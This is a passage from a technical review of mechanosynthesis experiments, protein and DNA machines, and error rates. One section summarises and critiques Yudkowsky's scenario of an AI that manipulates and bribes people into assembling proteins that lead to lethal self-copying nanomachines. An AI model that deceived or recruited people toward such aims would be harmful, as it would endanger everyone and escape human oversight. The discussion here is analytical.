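An ordinary STM has a sharp tip and a flat sample. In inverted-mode STM, the probe ends in a flat piece of silicon crystal, and the sharpest objects in the gap are molecules standing on the sample. When the probe passes over one of these molecules, most of the current runs through the molecule, so the scan shows the atoms of the probe. Each upright molecule produces its own image of the same probe, and a scan 200 nanometres wide contains several of these images.

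The upright molecules all have the same structure, which avoids the problem of unknown tips. When a molecule breaks or is used up, researchers move the probe to another one nearby. They can also examine one spot on the probe with several molecules and compare the images.

To make the probes, Barrera and colleagues etch pyramids 0.2 millimetres tall into a silicon wafer and cut the wafer into chips 3 millimetres square. A fresh pyramid ends in a point with a radius below 20 nanometres. Heating the chip at 1,200 °C in vacuum for five minutes cleans the point and rounds it to a radius of about a micrometre, leaving a flat terrace tens of nanometres wide at the top that serves as the build site. Heating the chip again produces a clean new terrace, and the researchers have done this at least a dozen times with similar results. They had also tried to form flat silicon tips inside the microscope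 by pressing them into the sample and applying a high voltage, which took from a few hours to a month.

A flat probe has to be nearly parallel to the sample. The molecules stand only about 0.3 nanometres tall in the scans, and a one-degree tilt raises one edge of a 20-nanometre-wide terrace by 0.35 nanometres. In one of the team's examples, a tilt of about that size put the top terrace out of reach. The researchers often mount the chip with an error of up to a degree, and correcting it with spacers is slow.

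### The molecular tool

The company's first experimental paper on these tools, by Taleana Huff and colleagues in 2025, was about getting suitable molecules to stand on silicon. Before that, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, the group had published patents instead of papers for more than a decade. Allis, a co-author, lists six criteria for a good tool. It should be symmetrical, bond strongly to the surface, and have a rigid body with loose legs. The legs should match the spacing of the silicon atoms. Researchers should be confident which way up the tool has landed, and its reactive end should be stable and easy to reach.

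Huff and colleagues tested these ideas on a small molecule with a germanium atom at its centre and four identical arms. Each arm is a carbon atom bonded to two hydrogen atoms and an iodine atom. Three arms attach to the silicon and the fourth points away from it. Removing the iodine from the fourth arm exposes a reactive carbon atom that could give up its fragment or accept another.

The tool in the later experiments is larger. Its body is an adamantane cage, the smallest of what chemists call diamondoids, with a germanium atom in place of one of its ten carbons. The cage has three legs, each two carbon atoms long and ending in an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom. On silicon, the hydrogen splits off and the oxygen bonds to the surface. A pair of carbon atoms joined by a triple bond sits on top of the germanium, and an iodine atom caps the pair to stop it from reacting too early.

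The tool that Merkle and Freitas proposed for diamond held its carbon pair at both ends. In this tool, a single germanium atom holds the pair at one end, so only one bond has to break to release it.

The researchers heat the tool molecules to 39 °C in vacuum and let the vapour settle on the sample for about five minutes. Not all of the molecules land upright. A sharp metal tip shows mostly short lumps, which are probably molecules that landed badly or fell apart. The flat probe detects only the tallest features, and most of those are usable tools. When hydrogen covers the probe, however, only some of the tools still give good images, and the team does not yet know why.

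### One operation, step by step

The procedure is much the same whether the aim is to remove an atom or add carbon:

1. The researchers choose a tool, image the build site with it, and move it away from the site to uncap it. They raise the voltage to around 4 volts until the image suddenly jumps in height by 0.2 to 0.3 nanometres, which shows that the iodine has left. Doing this elsewhere keeps the iodine off the build site.
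2. They align the tool with the target. An uncapped tool shows the rows of silicon atoms but not the individual pairs within them, so the researchers use the sharper image from before as a map. They compare successive images to correct for drift.
3. They set the voltage to zero and switch off the feedback circuit. No current can flow, and because both sides are the same kind of silicon there is little electric field between them.
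4. They bring the probe and the tool together by a set distance, draw them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, they go 50 picometres deeper and try again. The step is less than half the length of the carbon pair.
5. They stop when the image changes in both height and sharpness, because this means that something different is now on the end of the tool.
6. They move the probe over a fresh tool, still capped with iodine, and inspect the build site with it.

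Voltage is therefore used for preparation, while movement alone drives the reaction that counts as mechanosynthesis. The evidence for the uncapping step is good. Ultraviolet light is known to break carbon-iodine bonds, and when Barrera and colleagues shone it on a sample, many molecules became taller and gave blurrier images, as they do after a voltage increase.

None of the three main papers gives the time for one operation. In Barrera and colleagues' example, the first approach was 200 picometres deep, and the reaction happened on the fourth, at 350 picometres. With the images before and after uncapping and the final inspection, that makes seven images for one hydrogen atom. As a rough guess, this would take seven minutes at a minute per image, which is about the pace of the silver experiments. The estimate excludes the time needed to find a good tool and prepare the probe.

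### Removing hydrogen

Barrera and colleagues removed hydrogen in 27 of 28 trials, but in seven of those the dangling bond appeared at the wrong site. So 20 of the 28 trials (71%) gave the intended result. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 85%.

The reaction was therefore more reliable than the positioning. Some of the misplaced dangling bonds may have formed in the right place and moved afterwards, because a dangling bond can hop between the two atoms of a silicon pair. The researchers can correct this error by scanning over the bond to push it back.

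In the one complete failure, the tool seems to have broken between two approaches. The next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area, and the team had to coat the whole probe with hydrogen again. Advancing in steps is vulnerable to this mistake because the right depth varies with the tool, the tilt and nearby defects, and the researchers judge it from images made with the same tool.

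Placing a carbon pair on hydrogen-covered silicon requires two dangling bonds facing each other across the trough between two rows. Barrera and colleagues made this pattern by removing a second hydrogen. All 24 attempts removed exactly one atom, 21 of them at the correct site, but each removal uses up a tool. A 20-millisecond voltage pulse through a capped tool, the kind of method Cowie and colleagues used, also removes hydrogen and leaves the tool reusable, so it is a quicker way to prepare many sites.

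### Adding carbon or removing silicon

Blue and colleagues used the same tool on bare silicon, where no hydrogen covers the surface atoms. When the tool and the silicon meet, the uncapped end of the carbon pair bonds to a silicon atom. The result depends on which bond breaks as they separate. If the bond to germanium breaks, the carbon stays on the silicon. If the silicon atom's bonds to the crystal break, the tool carries that atom away and leaves a hole. If the new bond between carbon and silicon breaks, both sides are unchanged, and the researchers try again, bringing them closer together.

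In 197 trials aimed at the centre of a silicon pair, the tool left its carbon behind 107 times, or 54%. In many of the other trials it pulled out a silicon atom. When the tool released its carbon, the carbon could settle across the trough between two rows, on top of one silicon pair or, rarely, between two neighbouring pairs in a row. Because the team had so little control over the result, it could reach a chosen arrangement only when that took about five operations or fewer.

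They then changed the tool to make it better at removing silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which should hold the carbon pair more tightly (the calculated bond strength rises from 5.21 to 5.49 eV). They also shortened each leg by one carbon atom so that the tool could attach to the sample in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and it never left carbon behind. By the statistical method in the company's papers, its true success rate is at least 94% at 4 kelvin and at least 96% at 77 kelvin.

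Blue and colleagues credit the improvement to changing a single atom. The stronger bond makes this plausible, but they changed the legs at the same time, so the trials do not separate the two effects. The results at 77 kelvin are also useful because liquid nitrogen is much cheaper and easier to handle than liquid helium.

They used the new tool to carve an L shape by removing about ten silicon atoms, one after another. This uncovered part of the layer below, where the rows run at right angles to those above. They worked out the final structure by comparing their images with a simulation of one plausible arrangement.

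When silicon atoms are removed this way, the atoms left behind may form new bonds. Blue and colleagues used the first tool to remove one atom from each of two neighbouring pairs in adjacent rows, and the two leftover atoms joined to make a new pair across the trough. In another case, new pairs seemed to form in the middle of a scan. An operator choosing which atoms to remove therefore has to know in advance how the surface will respond.

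The stray silicon atoms that Blue and colleagues cleared away also came from carving. Some removals took one atom of a silicon pair and left the other loose on the surface. The researchers saw the loose atom in the image and removed it with another tool. This corrected a construction mistake, but one that was easy to fix, because the repair was the same operation the tools already performed well. No comparable repair exists yet for a carbon pair that bonds in the wrong place.

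### Placing carbon on prepared sites

Cowie and colleagues went back to the germanium tool but covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the sites where they wanted carbon. Their largest pattern was the X of nine carbon pairs. They also built a more complicated structure in four transfers. The first two placed carbon pairs next to each other along a row, and the other two added a second pair to each, making two chains of four carbon atoms.

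| Transfer | Successful trials | Yield | Range for the true yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| First carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| First pair extended to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Neighbouring pair extended to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Together, the four yields give a 70% chance of completing the whole structure without a mistake. They cover only attempts in which an uncapped tool met a correctly prepared site, so they exclude tools that broke earlier and sites that were prepared incorrectly.

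Simulations suggest that a transfer begins when one end of the carbon pair bonds to a silicon atom as the tool approaches. When the tool withdraws, the germanium bond breaks and the carbon pair briefly stands upright on the silicon. The pair then leans over the trough and bonds to the silicon atom on the other side. The spent tool is still close enough to attract the upright pair, which helps the pair tilt in the right direction.

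Extending a pair to four carbons involves more rearrangement, and the operator controls only where the tool goes. The new pair attaches to the one already bridging the trough. As the tool pulls back, one end of the old pair comes off the silicon, breaking a bond made in the first transfer, and the four carbons straighten into a chain between the surface and the tool. The chain's bond to the tool's germanium then breaks, and the free end drops onto the silicon.

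### Why preparing the site helped

The germanium tool left carbon on bare silicon 54% of the time, and on prepared sites it made the intended structure 93% of the time. The 54% includes carbon that settled in any position, so the difference would be larger if both rates counted only intended structures.

On bare silicon, nearly every surface atom can react, so the free end of the carbon pair can bond in several places. The hydrogen coating blocks nearly all of these sites and leaves two open at the right distance from each other, so once one end of the pair has bonded, the other has only one good place to bond.

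The coating also almost always stopped the tool from pulling out silicon, which Cowie and colleagues believe happened only once in their 351 trials. They do not explain in detail why hydrogen-covered silicon holds its atoms so firmly. Aim probably does not fully explain the difference between their results and those of Blue and colleagues. Cowie and colleagues aimed at the trough between two rows, and Blue and colleagues aimed at the centre of a silicon pair, but the latter group's success rate on bare silicon stayed between about 40% and 60%, depending on the site.

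The yield is also much higher than expected from the nearly equal bond strengths. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon's bond to the tool was stronger than its bond to the surface by only 0.06 eV, but the tool nearly always released the carbon. Their calculation used small molecules to represent the tool and the surface, and such a model cannot reliably predict which of two such similar bonds will break under strain.

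### What went wrong in the other trials

Of the 351 trials, 24 failed. In nine of these the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of leaving its carbon. The tool may have bent sideways or been slightly out of position, or the hydrogen may have tunnelled across to it. Another 11 trials produced one-off features that the researchers could not explain.

One wrong product recurred, but only in the last of the four transfers, where a finished four-carbon chain stands next to the pair that the tool is meant to extend. The tool may have attached its carbon to the finished chain, or it may have extended the correct pair and the new chain may then have bonded to the finished one instead of to the silicon.

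The last transfer also had the lowest yield. Some of the drop could be chance, since there were only 32 trials, but the recurring product suggests that crowding is part of the cause. Isolated pairs avoid crowding, but in a solid block every new atom has close neighbours, so the 84% is probably a better guide to building one than the 93%.

### How the researchers identify their products

An STM image shows where current flows most easily, so the team has to infer the atoms and bonds from it. Cowie and colleagues compared their images of single carbon pairs with simulated ones and found a close match. They also ruled out known surface defects and checked that images of the tool showed the change usually seen after it gives up carbon.

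In July 2026, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues reported a further check in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, making carbon pairs on bare silicon without molecular tools. They used electrons from an ordinary sharp metal tip to knock the hydrogen off acetylene, a gas whose molecules consist of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms. In six cases the molecule changed permanently into a new feature. Further pulses turned the new features into one another but never back into acetylene, as one would expect if they were all carbon pairs in different positions. Blue and colleagues had found the same three kinds of feature after using their tool.

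Because two such different methods agree, the identification of the carbon pairs is fairly convincing. A separate laboratory's result would be stronger support, since both methods rely on similar simulations by the same company. MacLean and colleagues also adjusted the simulations by choosing a version of DFT whose energies came closest to the experimental voltages, then shifting the energies further. Even so, the images for one arrangement of acetylene did not match well.

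The evidence for the four-carbon chains is weaker. Nobody had reported this structure before or has made it by another route. The simulated image has a dark line that the experimental image lacks, a difference Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. They calculate that the proposed structure is over 2 eV more stable than the alternatives. This supports the proposed structure, but a reaction under mechanical strain doesn't always end in the most stable state.

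MacLean and colleagues also suggest that if researchers learn to control the pulses that switch a carbon pair between positions, they might be able to repair carbon patterns by moving pairs that have settled in the wrong position. In those experiments, the pulses acted on bare silicon, and the researchers did not choose which position the pair would move to.

### Outside checks on the work

Apparently no other laboratory has repeated the experiments. The first paper on the method was still under review in June, when Thanabalasingam (2026) described the method at a Canadian physics congress in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*.

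The company has a financial interest in the outcome. Blue and colleagues declare that they all work or have worked there, that it wants to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing, and that it has filed patents on parts of the work. The company keeps the data behind their paper private as intellectual property, though academics can ask for them. This limits how far outsiders can check, for example, which trials the researchers counted and how they classified unclear images.

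Other groups could still test the main results. Barrera and colleagues explain how to etch, heat and hydrogenate the probes, and they provide the measurements that identify the tool molecule. A patent describes its synthesis. The remaining obstacles are obtaining these molecules and the custom equipment for heating and mounting the probe. A good first test would be to repeat the comparison between bare and prepared silicon, because the reported difference is large enough that a few dozen trials should reveal it.

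Most public comment so far has come from people inside the company and from supporters of molecular nanotechnology. Surface scientists outside the company seem to have published little or nothing about the results.

### What the results mean for Smalley's objections

Allis describes the 2026 experiments as the first mechanosynthesis with hydrogen, silicon and carbon, and as "resolving a feasibility debate" more than thirty years old. They were not the first with silicon, since Oyabu and colleagues removed single silicon atoms by force alone in 2003. The claim about carbon is much stronger and bears directly on what Smalley wrote.

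Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection was that a tool would not release what it carried. On prepared sites, the tool released its carbon and formed the intended structure in 327 of 351 trials, so sticking is not a fundamental barrier for this fragment. It is still a real difficulty, because on bare silicon the same tool often came away with a silicon atom attached to its end, much as Smalley feared. The researchers had to prepare the surface carefully to prevent this.

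Smalley also argued there was no room for enough fingers to control every atom in a reaction. In these experiments the operator controls only the position of one molecule and does not guide the carbon pair as it tips over the trough. Drexler had said this kind of control would be enough, and for these reactions he was right. But the operator can make only structures that the atoms settle into by themselves, so each new product needs a reaction path that happens to lead to it.

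Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary for readers interested in cryonics (preserving bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them), similarly argues that the two finger problems turned out to be matters of design in these limited systems. It also lists what is still missing, including ways to reload tools and run many at once.

Smalley's prediction that few reactions would work reliably has held up better. The company's tools can remove hydrogen or silicon atoms from silicon, and can add a pair of carbon atoms to silicon or to another carbon pair. All four reactions use the same reactive end on the same face of a silicon crystal. By comparison, Freitas and Merkle's scheme for diamond requires nine tools and 65 reaction sequences. Two of Smalley's other claims remain untested: that complex chemistry needs something like an enzyme in water, and that self-copying assemblers are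 impossible.

The carbon structures also differ chemically from diamond. In the proposed chains, each carbon atom bonds to two neighbours in a line, whereas in diamond each bonds to four. Building diamond would require reactions that join chains sideways and add hydrogen where a bond should end. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts show that the company is moving on to carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogen atoms. A pair with hydrogen at only one end would have to arrive the right way round, so those experiments will test control over orientation as well as position.

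Nobody has shown how to reload a used tool with carbon, so each transfer needs a new tool that chemists have made in a flask. The method also needs a flat build site, because a structure as tall as the tools would probably act as a sharp tip itself and make the images harder to interpret. Nobody has used the method to make a moving part. Everything Cowie and colleagues built is fixed to the probe, and the longest chain has four carbon atoms.

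Speed is also limited, because one probe does one thing at a time. In an online discussion of the results, gene-h's *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* (2026), a commenter using the name of Jeremy Barton, one of the company's authors, wrote that the next task is to make large numbers of manipulators. The commenter suggested that atomically precise tools might build manipulators that copy themselves, or that researchers might start with cruder ones that they could already make from proteins, DNA and nanoelectronics.

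## Starting from proteins and DNA instead of probes

Drexler's first paper on molecular manufacturing proposed starting with machines made of protein. It was published in 1981, eight years before Eigler deliberately moved an atom with a probe. Living cells are full of protein machines, so the slow progress of probes on diamond is little evidence against the early stages of this route. But the later stages are supposed to produce machines made of diamond-like solids, and would face some of the same chemical problems.

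### Yudkowsky's staged scenario

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, contains the best-known version of this route as a threat. In its scenario, an AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make the proteins they encode, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. These form a "first-stage nanofactory", which builds the next machines, which in turn build what Yudkowsky calls diamondoid bacteria. The bacteria copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air, spread around the world and into people's bodies, and kill everyone at the same moment.

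Yudkowsky had been describing this route for years. In one earlier version, the first builder works like a ribosome controlled by sound, and two more generations of machines follow before the diamondoid ones. In another, the whole sequence takes about a week once the AI can predict how proteins fold.

He calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might do better. He also points out that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict protein folding, and that they stopped raising this objection after AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. He is right that the objection has lost its force, but it applied only to the first stage.

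Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case more fully in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a technology can be physically possible and still be beyond the first smarter-than-human AIs. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could develop molecular manufacturing, because they think the problem is mostly design and the testing would not take very long. The book's takeover story does not use atomically precise manufacturing, and they say their argument does not depend on it.

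### Drexler's original argument

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, started from parts that cells already contain, including rods, cables, rotating bearings and motors like the one that spins a bacterium's tail. An engineer who could design new proteins could combine parts like these into machines that hold molecules, bring them together and make them react at a chosen place.

At the time, nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied that a designer has an easier job than a scientist, because the designer can choose proteins that fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, there would be about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. Evolution does not select for predictability, since a natural protein only has to fold reliably, whether or not a chemist can work out how.

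To reject the whole route, he wrote, a critic would have to believe at least one of three things:

- protein design will remain infeasible
- complex machines cannot be made of protein
- protein machines cannot build a second generation of machines from other materials.

Protein design is now feasible. *De novo design of protein nanoparticles with integrated functional motifs*, published in January 2026, reports 34 new protein particles that assemble themselves as intended. The structures the researchers determined in detail closely matched the designs.

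In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler writes that deep learning has opened the path after 40 years of disappointing progress. But he also says a long chain of developments remains, from engineering systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. Yudkowsky's scenarios follow much the same path but cover those later generations in a sentence or two.

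### The ribosome as a working assembler

The ribosome shows that a molecular machine can assemble products from instructions. It reads a strand of messenger RNA three letters at a time, and each group of three specifies one amino acid. Small molecules called transfer RNA carry the amino acids to the ribosome. The ribosome holds the right one against the end of the growing protein chain until the two bond, then moves to the next three letters.

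By standard textbook figures, a bacterial ribosome adds 15 to 20 amino acids per second and inserts a wrong one about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 additions. It makes a typical protein of 300 amino acids in 15 to 20 seconds, and 74% to 97% of the copies contain no wrong amino acid. No probe comes close to this speed and accuracy. At the 93% yield that Cowie and colleagues achieved for a first carbon pair, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be less than one in a billion.

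Cells make even fewer errors when they check for mistakes and fix them. Drexler cites an error rate of about one in 10¹¹ for copying DNA in some cells. The final error rate is roughly the initial error rate multiplied by the share of mistakes that the check misses. If a machine gets one part in 100,000 wrong and its checks miss one mistake in 1,000, about one part in 100 million will still be wrong.

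However, the ribosome can make only a narrow range of products. It uses about 20 building blocks, each a ready-made molecule of 10 to 25 atoms, joins them with a single kind of bond, and controls only their order in the chain. The chain then folds into its final shape by itself, largely because some of its amino acids attract water and others repel it. Water therefore helps shape the protein, and most proteins stop working if they dry out or get too hot.

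Yudkowsky and Soares call ribosomes universal factories, at least for the building blocks of life. They also point to algae, which are solar-powered and only about a micrometre wide, and can double in number in less than a day. Algae prove that microscopic self-copying machines are possible, but an isolated ribosome cannot copy itself. Copying takes the whole cell, including its membrane, its energy supply and its thousands of kinds of protein.

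### Machines that researchers have built from proteins and DNA

Designing a protein that holds one shape is much easier than designing one that moves. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes Tumbleweed, the most advanced artificial protein walker so far, which is mostly made from natural parts. Tumbleweed has three legs, and each foot is a natural protein that grips a particular DNA sequence only when a certain small molecule is present. These sequences repeat in a fixed order along the track.

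To make Tumbleweed walk, the researchers wash it with three solutions in turn, each containing two of the three small molecules. Two feet are attached at any time. When the solution changes, one of them detaches, and the third foot drifts until it reaches its own sequence further along. Natural motors usually move by changing shape, as Trossmann and Höcker explain in *Protein engineering*, a 2026 review. Tumbleweed instead reaches the next site by random motion, and the solution determines which foot can bind there.

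Each of Tumbleweed's steps covers 16 nanometres and takes 7 seconds. Individual walkers took up to 11 steps before falling off, but they often stepped too far. The tracked foot was on the intended site 65% of the time and on a more distant one 35%. The team's model predicts an average speed of about 1.2 nanometres per second on a long track. Kinesin, a natural motor that hauls cargo through cells, can take 200 steps per second, about 1,400 times as many as Tumbleweed.

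Nilsson and colleagues say they used existing parts to avoid a basic limit of current protein design, the difficulty of creating proteins with the right dynamics for a motor. So the advances in protein design that impressed Drexler and Yudkowsky don't yet extend fully to machines. DNA motors can be faster. According to JST's *Achieving movement speed and run-length similar to natural proteins* (2025), a Japanese group's motor, made from DNA and a nanoparticle, reached 30 nanometres per second and travelled 3 micrometres.

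DNA is easier to design with than protein because its strands pair by simple rules. In DNA origami, hundreds of short synthetic strands fold one long strand, usually from a virus, into a chosen shape. *A DNA molecular printer capable of programmable positioning and patterning* (Benson, Carrascosa Marzo and colleagues, 2022) describes something like a tiny plotter built with this method. A rail slides across a flat canvas and a sleeve slides along the rail. The operator adds DNA strands that lock both in place, then other strands that release them. The design allows 56 positions about 10 nanometres apart. In tests of nine positions, 51% of the sleeves were in their programmed positions.

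The sleeve also carries a strand that helps "ink" strands attach to the canvas beneath it. Benson and colleagues printed two dots in opposite corners this way, though some ink also attached in the wrong places. The printer positions a catalyst, so it is a step towards positional assembly. But ordinary DNA pairing holds the ink in place, and it is much weaker than the bonds in a stiff solid.

Chemists have also made assemblers from much smaller molecules. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring that travels along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. It does roughly what a ribosome does, but takes hours to form each bond and uses up the thread that holds its instructions. *Recent Advancements in Information Ratchet Design*, a 2026 review, describes newer ring-and-thread machines that respond to both the position and the orientation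 of a cone-shaped ring. These give chemists more control over movement, which is a separate problem from building a product.

### DNA robots that copy themselves

One artificial system does copy itself, in a limited sense. In *Toward 3D DNA Industrial Nanorobots*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues made robots about 100 nanometres across, each made of three DNA plates joined like the corner of a box. As the solution cools, each robot picks up three loose plates and folds them into a matching corner. Ultraviolet light welds the new corner together, and heat releases it. Like a newly copied strand of DNA, the new corner is the complement of the original, so it takes two rounds to reproduce the original form.

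In one cycle, each robot produced an average of 0.45 new ones. A count under the microscope gave almost the same result, 0.41. When the researchers left out the robots, they detected no new corners, so the plates were not assembling by themselves. If the rate stayed the same and plates never ran out, the number of robots would double about every two cycles. A similar procedure for making corners marked with gold takes about a day per cycle, mostly for slow cooling.

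The researchers also tested how much accuracy matters. Without the strands that fold the loose plates into position, each robot made only 0.17 copies on average. Robots whose own plates had not been welded together were floppy and made 0.12 copies.

Zhou and colleagues had to supply the plates, which are complicated objects that the robots cannot make. The robots copy only the arrangement of three ready-made parts.

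| Machine | Speed | Accuracy or yield | What controls it | Does it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | 15–20 amino acids per second | One error in 1,000 to 10,000 | Messenger RNA | Only as part of a living cell |
| Tumbleweed (Nilsson and colleagues) | One step in 7 seconds | Intended site 65% of the time | Changes of solution | No |
| DNA printer (Benson and colleagues) | – | 51% of sleeves in the right place | Added DNA strands | No |
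| DNA robot (Zhou and colleagues) | About a day per cycle | 0.45 new robots per robot | Heat and ultraviolet light | Yes, from ready-made plates |

All three artificial machines in the table need an operator or a computer to change their surroundings at every stage. *A tunable autonomous RNA-fueled micro-engine* (2026) reports that most artificial pumps, walkers, rotors and switches either need outside control or cannot run on their own. According to Lund University's *Researchers mimic life's own engines*, the next goal is for Tumbleweed to walk without such control. Needing outside control is not a problem in a laboratory, but Yudkowsky's machines would have to work in the open air.

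### From soft machines to stiff ones

Nobody appears to have tested the claim that protein machines can build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials. Drexler acknowledged in 1981 that the need for water and moderate temperatures would limit protein machines. The diamond-building reactions that Freitas and Merkle designed need the opposite conditions.

The main problem is that their tools are too reactive. In Mann and colleagues' calculations, the carbon-pair tool pulled hydrogen atoms off other tools. Proteins and water both contain a lot of hydrogen, so an exposed tool would probably react with the protein arm holding it or the surrounding water. Water would also react with the dangling bonds on the diamond before the tool arrived.

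A protein arm might also be too floppy. Benson and colleagues simulated their DNA printer in its locked position and found that the sleeve could still move by about 2.5 nanometres in one direction and 5 in the other. By Peng and colleagues' calculations, the carbon-pair tool has to land within 0.1 nanometres of its target. If 2.5 nanometres is the typical distance *x* that heat moves the sleeve, its stiffness is roughly

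*k*ₛ ≈ *k*T / *x*² ≈ 0.0007 newtons per metre

at room temperature. This is about 15,000 times less than the 10 newtons per metre in the earlier example of Drexler's arm. A smaller, better-braced device would do better, but it would have a long way to go.

Enzymes avoid both problems to some extent. An enzyme holds the reacting molecules together in a small pocket, so it hardly matters if the rest of the protein wobbles. The pocket can also keep water out, and some natural enzymes handle highly reactive fragments this way. But each new build site on a growing block of diamond would have to fit into a pocket of the right shape, with no stray hydrogen close enough to react.

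Yudkowsky and Soares argue that proteins already make things out of other materials, and give bone and wood as examples. In bone, proteins guide the growth of hard mineral crystals, but the crystals form from dissolved ions that settle into place by themselves. In wood, enzymes help make small molecules that link into lignin, a tough network of covalent bonds. The linking is largely random, and the molecular fragments that link are far less reactive than a bare carbon tool.

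Diatoms may be a better example. These single-celled algae build intricate shells of glass, a stiff covalent solid, in water at ordinary temperatures, but the atoms within the glass are disordered. These examples show that living things can make stiff materials with soft machinery, but none involves placing each atom of a stiff solid.

Yudkowsky and Soares think genes could almost certainly code for tiny devices that can manipulate single atoms. They suggest that evolution never produced one because an arm for manipulating atoms is useless until it is complete. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show that such an arm would work.

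Drexler's original plan is more gradual. His first protein machines would carry out reactions that organic chemists already use at moderate temperatures, but at chosen places on a large molecule. They would not have to build diamond, only compact parts with covalent bonds in all three dimensions. Machines made from these parts could then work dry, at low pressure, with more reactive tools. Chemists can already make small, stiff cages such as adamantane in a flask, so the parts themselves are plausible.

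The difficult step is getting from parts to a dry machine. The protein machines would have to make many different parts and join them accurately. Something would then have to remove the water, keep it out and supply the new machines with purified ingredients. Drexler gave general reasons to expect that this is possible, but he did not work out a design for the transition. A superintelligence might produce one, but the design would depend on reactions that nobody has tried yet.

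A microscope can hold a tool far more steadily than a wobbly protein can, so sceptics also ask why anyone would use a protein. The reason is that a microscope has only one probe, while bacteria can cheaply make trillions of copies of a protein once its design works. Proteins could therefore solve the shortage of manipulators that limits work with probes, but they would not solve the chemistry.

### Whether biology would be enough

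A common reply is that an AI would not need diamond. It could work with proteins and cells, which already copy themselves outdoors, and design better ones. This avoids the hardest step in the scenario. Evolution has to proceed through small changes that each do no serious harm, but a designer can change many things at once, so there may well be useful biological machines that evolution could never reach.

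Protein is also a better material than the comparison with diamond suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the forces that hold a folded protein in shape to static cling, and say they are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. But the chain itself is covalent, as they mention in a note, and some proteins also have covalent links between different parts of the chain. The critical reply *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that resistance to tension, compression and impact are different kinds of strength, and that a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some protein materials. Flexibility is useful too, because many enzymes have to change shape as they work.

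Machines made of protein instead of diamond would also lack much of what made the machines in *AGI Ruin* frightening. Yudkowsky and Soares expect replicators made of diamond or iron to cut through living cells as a lawnmower cuts grass. Protein machines would not have this advantage over living organisms, and they would need conditions in which proteins survive.

No one can yet build a self-copying cell from scratch either. *Bottom-Up Synthetic Biology for Artificial Cell Design*, a 2026 review, still lists replication and division among the features that researchers are trying to design. An AI could avoid that problem by modifying living cells, but the danger would then be a biological attack. Evidence that such an attack is possible would not make diamondoid machines more likely.

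## From measured yields to a machine that copies itself

The table compares results from the lines of work and the ribosome on the six measures introduced at the start. It leaves out diamond, for which no yield has yet been reported.

| Work | Rate | Yield | Range of reactions | Longest sequence | Conditions | Error repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding silver atoms (Chen and colleagues) | About one move a minute | 100% within five moves, in the best 100 episodes | None | 42 atoms in 66 moves | 5 K | Move the atom again |
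| Removing hydrogen from silicon (Achal and colleagues) | One site every 4 seconds | Over 85% before repair | Removing and restoring hydrogen | 62 sites without an error | 4.5 K | About a second per site |
| Placing arsenic in silicon (Stock and colleagues) | – | 97% | One element | Four atoms | Vacuum, then heat | None for a misplaced atom |
| Fusing carbon rings (Sellies and colleagues) | – | 73% for each starting ring | Unmasking, fusing and opening rings | At least nine steps | 5 K | None after a bad fusion |
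| Adding carbon pairs (Cowie and colleagues) | Not reported | 84% to 97% | Adding carbon to silicon or to carbon | Nine separate pairs, or four transfers in a structure with chains | 4 K | None for a misplaced pair |
| Removing silicon atoms (Blue and colleagues) | Not reported | 163 of 163 | Removing silicon | About ten atoms | 4 K and 77 K | Remove stray atoms |
| Protein walker (Nilsson and colleagues) | One step in 7 seconds | 65% on the intended site | None | 11 steps | Water | None |
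| Ribosome | 15–20 amino acids per second | 99.9% to 99.99% | One kind of bond | Hundreds of amino acids | Warm water | Cells destroy many faulty proteins |

No entry in the table does well on every measure. The ribosome is fast and accurate but makes only one kind of bond, and the tool that never failed can only remove atoms. The carbon transfers come closest to the machinery that Drexler, Freitas and Merkle had in mind, so most of the calculations below start from those transfers.

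### How errors multiply

When every step in a sequence has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *N* steps is

*p*ᴺ.

If the steps have different yields, the chance of completing them all without a mistake is the product of those yields. For Cowie and colleagues' two carbon chains together, that product is 70%. Some of the yields come from only a few dozen trials, so the true figure could be from about 59% to 84%.

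The yield for a first carbon pair is 93%. If every step had that yield, ten steps in a row would succeed 48% of the time, and a hundred would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts.

A long sequence of *N* steps has an even chance of success if each step's failure rate is about 0.69/*N*. For a million steps, that is about 7 failures in 10 million. Of the 351 carbon transfers, 24 failed, or 6.8%, which is about 100,000 times that rate.

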